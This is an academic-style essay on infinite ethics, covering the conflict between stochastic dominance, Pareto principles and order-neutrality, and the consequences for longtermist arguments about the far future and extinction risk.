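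Schoenfield rejects stochastic dominance when some outcomes are incomparable. Wilkinson quotes her view that a decision theory should not require anything that makes no sense given our concern with value. Someone who cares only about outcomes can object that choosing the sweetened act is certain not to produce a better outcome. So the case for dropping the condition depends on whether a consequentialist can care about the chances of good outcomes as well as which outcome results.

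The case is weaker if the clinic's outcomes are equally good, as those who put neutrality before Pareto believe. Statewise Dominance implies that two acts are equally good if they are sure to have equally good outcomes. Ranking the strong treatment higher would then violate Statewise Dominance, which most consequentialists would be very reluctant to give up.

### Accepting that neither treatment is better

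Finally, one could deny that the strong treatment is the better act. This is easier to accept if "a good outcome" means a good world, because the strong treatment doesn't make a better world any more likely. On this view, an act is still better if it makes a good world more likely, but not necessarily if it gives every patient a higher chance of recovery.

Hong and Russell's theorem gives this some support, since anyone who keeps their other three principles has to give up Ex Ante Pareto. They point out that without Ex Ante Pareto, an act that puts everyone at some risk of harm can be worse than one that puts everyone at a greater risk of the same harm. But in their example, one game is sure to produce more cakes, which is a reason to override people's individual prospects. In the clinic, the weak treatment has no better outcome in its favour.

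If the treatments are equally good acts, adding a free cup of tea for one patient to the weak one would make it the better choice. If they are incomparable, neither the tea nor a much larger bonus for any finite number of patients would settle which is better.

On the common view that an act is permissible if no available act is better, the clinic may use either treatment in each case. A doctor might still feel obliged to give each patient the best available chance, but a consequentialist can't appeal to that obligation unless it makes the act or its outcome better.

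Suppose the same patients come whichever treatment the clinic uses, and the results are independent. Even with far more extreme numbers, the clinic could permissibly choose a treatment that cures one patient in a million over one that cures all but one in a million, because infinitely many people would still do better under each treatment than under the other. But if the stronger treatment never failed, it would be better by Pareto, and the clinic would have to use it.

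## Consequences for arguments about the far future

Longtermists hold that which acts are best depends largely on their effects on the far future. If the future has no end, their arguments can run into the same conflict as the perpetual clinic.

The usual argument is that humanity could sustain an astronomical number of happy lives if it settled space, so utilitarians should above all try to make such a future more likely. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, cites an early version by Bostrom. Suppose there will be a million billion good lives if humanity survives this century, and none if it doesn't. Raising the probability of survival by one in a million then adds a billion lives in expectation, while saving a thousand people today adds only a thousand.

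This argument needs the condition that a higher chance is better, because otherwise a slightly higher probability of survival would not be an improvement. But the condition alone doesn't imply that the improvement outweighs nearer goods. Tarsney and Wilkinson list three further assumptions needed for that conclusion: value adds up across people, everyone counts equally wherever and whenever they live, and the value of an act is its expected total value.

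In a universe with infinitely many good lives, neither gain changes the total, so longtermists need another way to rank acts.

### Comparing chances person by person

Tarsney and Wilkinson extend Additivity to acts with uncertain results. For each possible person and each level of welfare, we take the probability that the person has that level under one act and subtract the probability under the other. We multiply each difference by the level of welfare and add up the results:

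Σ v × (P(V(l) = v) − Q(V(l) = v))

P and Q are the probabilities under the two acts, and V(l) is the value at location *l*. Someone who doesn't exist counts as 0. The first act is better if the sum is positive or grows without limit in every order of summation.

In one of their examples, each act has two equally likely results:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
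| First act, result 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| First act, result 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second act, result 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second act, result 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone else has the same chances under both acts, so we can ignore them. The first three people have an expected total of 3 under the first act and 2 under the second, so the first act is better.

According to Tarsney and Wilkinson, every existing proposal for ranking risky acts implies this rule when combined with Additivity. The rule doesn't order people or times. It also doesn't settle cases like Egregious Energy, where Local Expectations and Wilkinson's alternative conflict.

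However, in the conflict that Jonsson and Peterson found, the rule agrees with Local Expectations if the same patients come to the clinic either way. It then favours the strong treatment, even when that treatment has no chance of leading to a better outcome. Tarsney and Wilkinson state the rule only for acts whose possible worlds each have a positive probability, which excludes the clinic, but it extends naturally to that case because the formula uses only each person's own chances.

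Anyone who wants to keep the condition on outcomes has to ask whether a longtermist act has any chance of a better outcome. Tarsney and Wilkinson don't discuss the 2020 result or sort acts this way, but many of their examples help answer the question.

### Acts with finite effects

If an act affects only finitely many lives and everything else is the same either way, Additivity ranks the outcomes, because there are only finitely many differences to add up. As in a finite world, an act with a higher expected sum must have some chance of a better outcome, so the conflict does not arise.

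Arguments about a vast but finite future are of this kind, and Tarsney and Wilkinson think these arguments roughly describe our situation. Even in an infinite universe, our influence can't travel faster than light, and heat death will probably end life as we know it after a finite time.

On some versions of the standard cosmological model, random fluctuations after heat death will keep producing brains and even whole galaxies forever. This complicates arguments about the far future because our acts might change which ones appear, for example through tiny effects on gravity. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that we can ignore this possibility, because we have no evidence that one act makes any particular fluctuation more likely than another act does.

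That reply works if we compare each person's chances, but not if we keep the conditions on order and outcomes. Suppose saving a drowning child would reshuffle these distant lives, with infinitely many going better and infinitely many going worse. Neither outcome would be better than the other, for the same reason as with worlds A and B, so saving the child would not be the better act. If this cosmology is right, the conflict affects almost everything we do, which is a strong reason to give up one of the conditions. But Tarsney and Wilkinson note that we may have reason to reject these versions of the model because they imply infinitely many such brains.

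In *Every History*, Knutzen raises a separate worry that applies even if our effects are finite. He argues that an infinite universe would contain every physically possible finite history. Whatever we choose, near-duplicates of us elsewhere choose otherwise, so the overall pattern of value stays the same. But under Additivity we compare particular lives, not overall patterns, so saving the child still makes the world better.

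### Changing the chance of a single event

Suppose an act raises the probability of human survival from 0.90 to 0.91, and good lives will continue forever if humanity survives. Additivity implies that survival is better than extinction, provided that not existing counts as 0.

If the results of acting and not acting are independent, the probability that humanity survives with the act but would have died out without it is 0.91 × 0.10 = 0.091. If the act never causes extinction when humanity would otherwise have survived, this probability is 0.01. Either way, the act has some chance of a better outcome, so all three conditions allow us to call it better.

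Tarsney and Wilkinson describe a similar case in which the probability that an infinite population will exist rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Each of infinitely many possible people gains 0.01 in expectation, so the total expected gain is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh it. They conclude that if we can compare infinite effects, these effects strengthen the case for longtermism, since nearly all of them would be in the far future. The drawback is fanaticism, which means that even the tiniest chance of an infinite improvement takes priority over every finite concern.

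The case for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI has this form, since it concerns the probability of a single event. The 2020 result, which is not about AI, does not undermine this case if survival is the better outcome.

For humanity to have any chance of surviving forever, later risks must also become very small. With a 1% risk of extinction every century, the probability of surviving *n* centuries is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches 0, and the expected number of centuries survived is 99. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the probability of surviving forever is about 98%. Carlsmith agrees with the philosopher David Thorstad that longtermism depends on the risk falling after a dangerous period, and finds such a fall plausible, especially given how advanced AI might develop.

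The assumption that all the later lives will be good is harder to defend. Tarsney and Wilkinson describe an infinite population in which infinitely many people have +1 and infinitely many have −1. Their rule doesn't determine whether making this population more likely is an improvement.

The same problem arises even if bad lives are very rare. If one life in a billion is bad, an endless future still contains infinitely many bad lives. The good and bad lives both have infinite sums, so Additivity does not rank survival above extinction. Adding up value in order of time would rank survival higher, because the running total keeps growing. So even the simplest argument for survival may require us to give up the condition on order.

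An act could also change which values shape the future. In another of Tarsney and Wilkinson's cases, an act makes it more likely that people's welfare will be 2, 6, 2, 6, … rather than 3, 4, 3, 4, …, perhaps by making future societies less averse to inequality. Averaged in order of time, welfare is 4 in the first stream and 3.5 in the second. But if the same people exist in both, infinitely many are better off by 2 in the first stream and infinitely many are worse off by 1, so Additivity can't rank the streams.

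### Changing every generation's odds

Some acts might instead improve the odds separately for each generation. Suppose a new constitution would raise the chance of flourishing from 0.50 to 0.51 for each of infinitely many generations, with independent results. This is the perpetual clinic with generations in place of patients. If the order of the generations doesn't matter, adopting the constitution has probability 0 of leading to a better outcome, even though it gives every generation a better chance.

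The conflict disappears if the future is finite, as it does for clinics that close. Over 10,000 generations, the new constitution would have a probability of about 0.92 of leading to more flourishing generations.

Having the constitution's survival depend on a single early event isn't enough to avoid the conflict. That event would also have to determine how later generations fare, not just their odds of faring well.

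The conflict can arise even without an endless future if we accept evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for as well as what it causes. In an earlier online essay, *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith imagines choosing between a family vacation and a $5,000 donation that will save a life. If infinitely many people very much like you face the same choice elsewhere in the universe, your donation is strong evidence that they donate too.

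By the same reasoning, a doctor who prescribes a treatment for one patient has evidence that infinitely many similar doctors are prescribing it. If their patients' results are independent, the doctor faces a version of the clinic case in which the patients are spread across space instead of time. An ordinary medical decision could then make the three conditions conflict.

### When acts change who is born

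Rankings based on people can also fail when there is no uncertainty. In Jonsson's Depletion case, a society can conserve its resources or use them up:

| Person born in period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Later periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deplete | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

If the same people are born either way, conserving is better by Additivity, because the first two people lose 2 in total and the gains to the rest are infinite.

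But a resource policy would affect who is born. Suppose that from period 3 onward, entirely different people exist under each policy. Each person who exists only if we conserve then adds 2 to the sum, and each who exists only if we deplete subtracts 1. Both groups are infinite, so Additivity does not rank the policies, even though every later person would be better off under conservation than their counterpart under depletion.

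If each location is a person at a particular time, the differences are again −1, −1, +1, +1, and so on, no matter who is born. Conserving is better, and we don't need to add the differences in any particular order.

Someone who prefers to treat people as locations could add a rule that compares people in pairs. The rule could favour conserving without using birth dates, because no matter how we match the later people under the two policies, the one who lives under conservation is better off. The rule wouldn't help with the constitution, because some pairings would favour adopting it and others would favour rejecting it.

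The same problem affects attempts to improve future lives without making them more likely to exist. In one of Tarsney and Wilkinson's cases, infinitely many possible people each have a 10% chance of existing. An act raises each person's chance of having welfare 2 from 5% to 5.1% and lowers their chance of having welfare 1 from 5% to 4.9%. The basic rule fails because the sum has infinitely many positive terms and infinitely many negative ones. If we measure welfare from a baseline of 1, the negative terms vanish and the act counts as better. But this works only if the act doesn't change which people might exist.

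### Acting without a settled theory

Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that longtermism will probably survive if we can compare our infinite effects. If we usually can't, they think we would have good reason to reject the assumptions behind the standard argument.

Tarsney and Wilkinson consider several alternatives to extending the standard assumptions to infinite worlds, all of which weaken the case for longtermism. One is to discount future welfare at a fixed rate. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about 1/23,000 as much as one today. Others are to give priority to those close to us, to count only people who will exist whatever we do, or to ignore very small probabilities. They find all of these less plausible than extending the standard assumptions.

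Adding up value in order of time or space would keep many longtermist conclusions, but Carlsmith thinks it challenges one of the intuitions behind them. Longtermists often argue that future people matter as much as we do because location in time is morally irrelevant. But on some views that take space and time into account, moving infinitely many happy planets an inch closer together would be worth any finite amount of suffering. As Carlsmith acknowledges, these views don't imply that people matter more if they live nearer to us, which is the claim longtermists most need to reject.

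In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith advises helping humanity reach "a wise and empowered future" for now and letting our successors work out what to do about infinities. Carlsmith would be nervous about anyone who quit a job reducing biological risks to help humanity break out of a computer simulation.

We can follow this advice without first choosing between the three conditions. But it still assumes that a future shaped by wise successors would be better than the alternatives. Someone who thinks order doesn't matter may be unable to say that it would be better than another future if both are endless and contain infinitely many good and bad lives.
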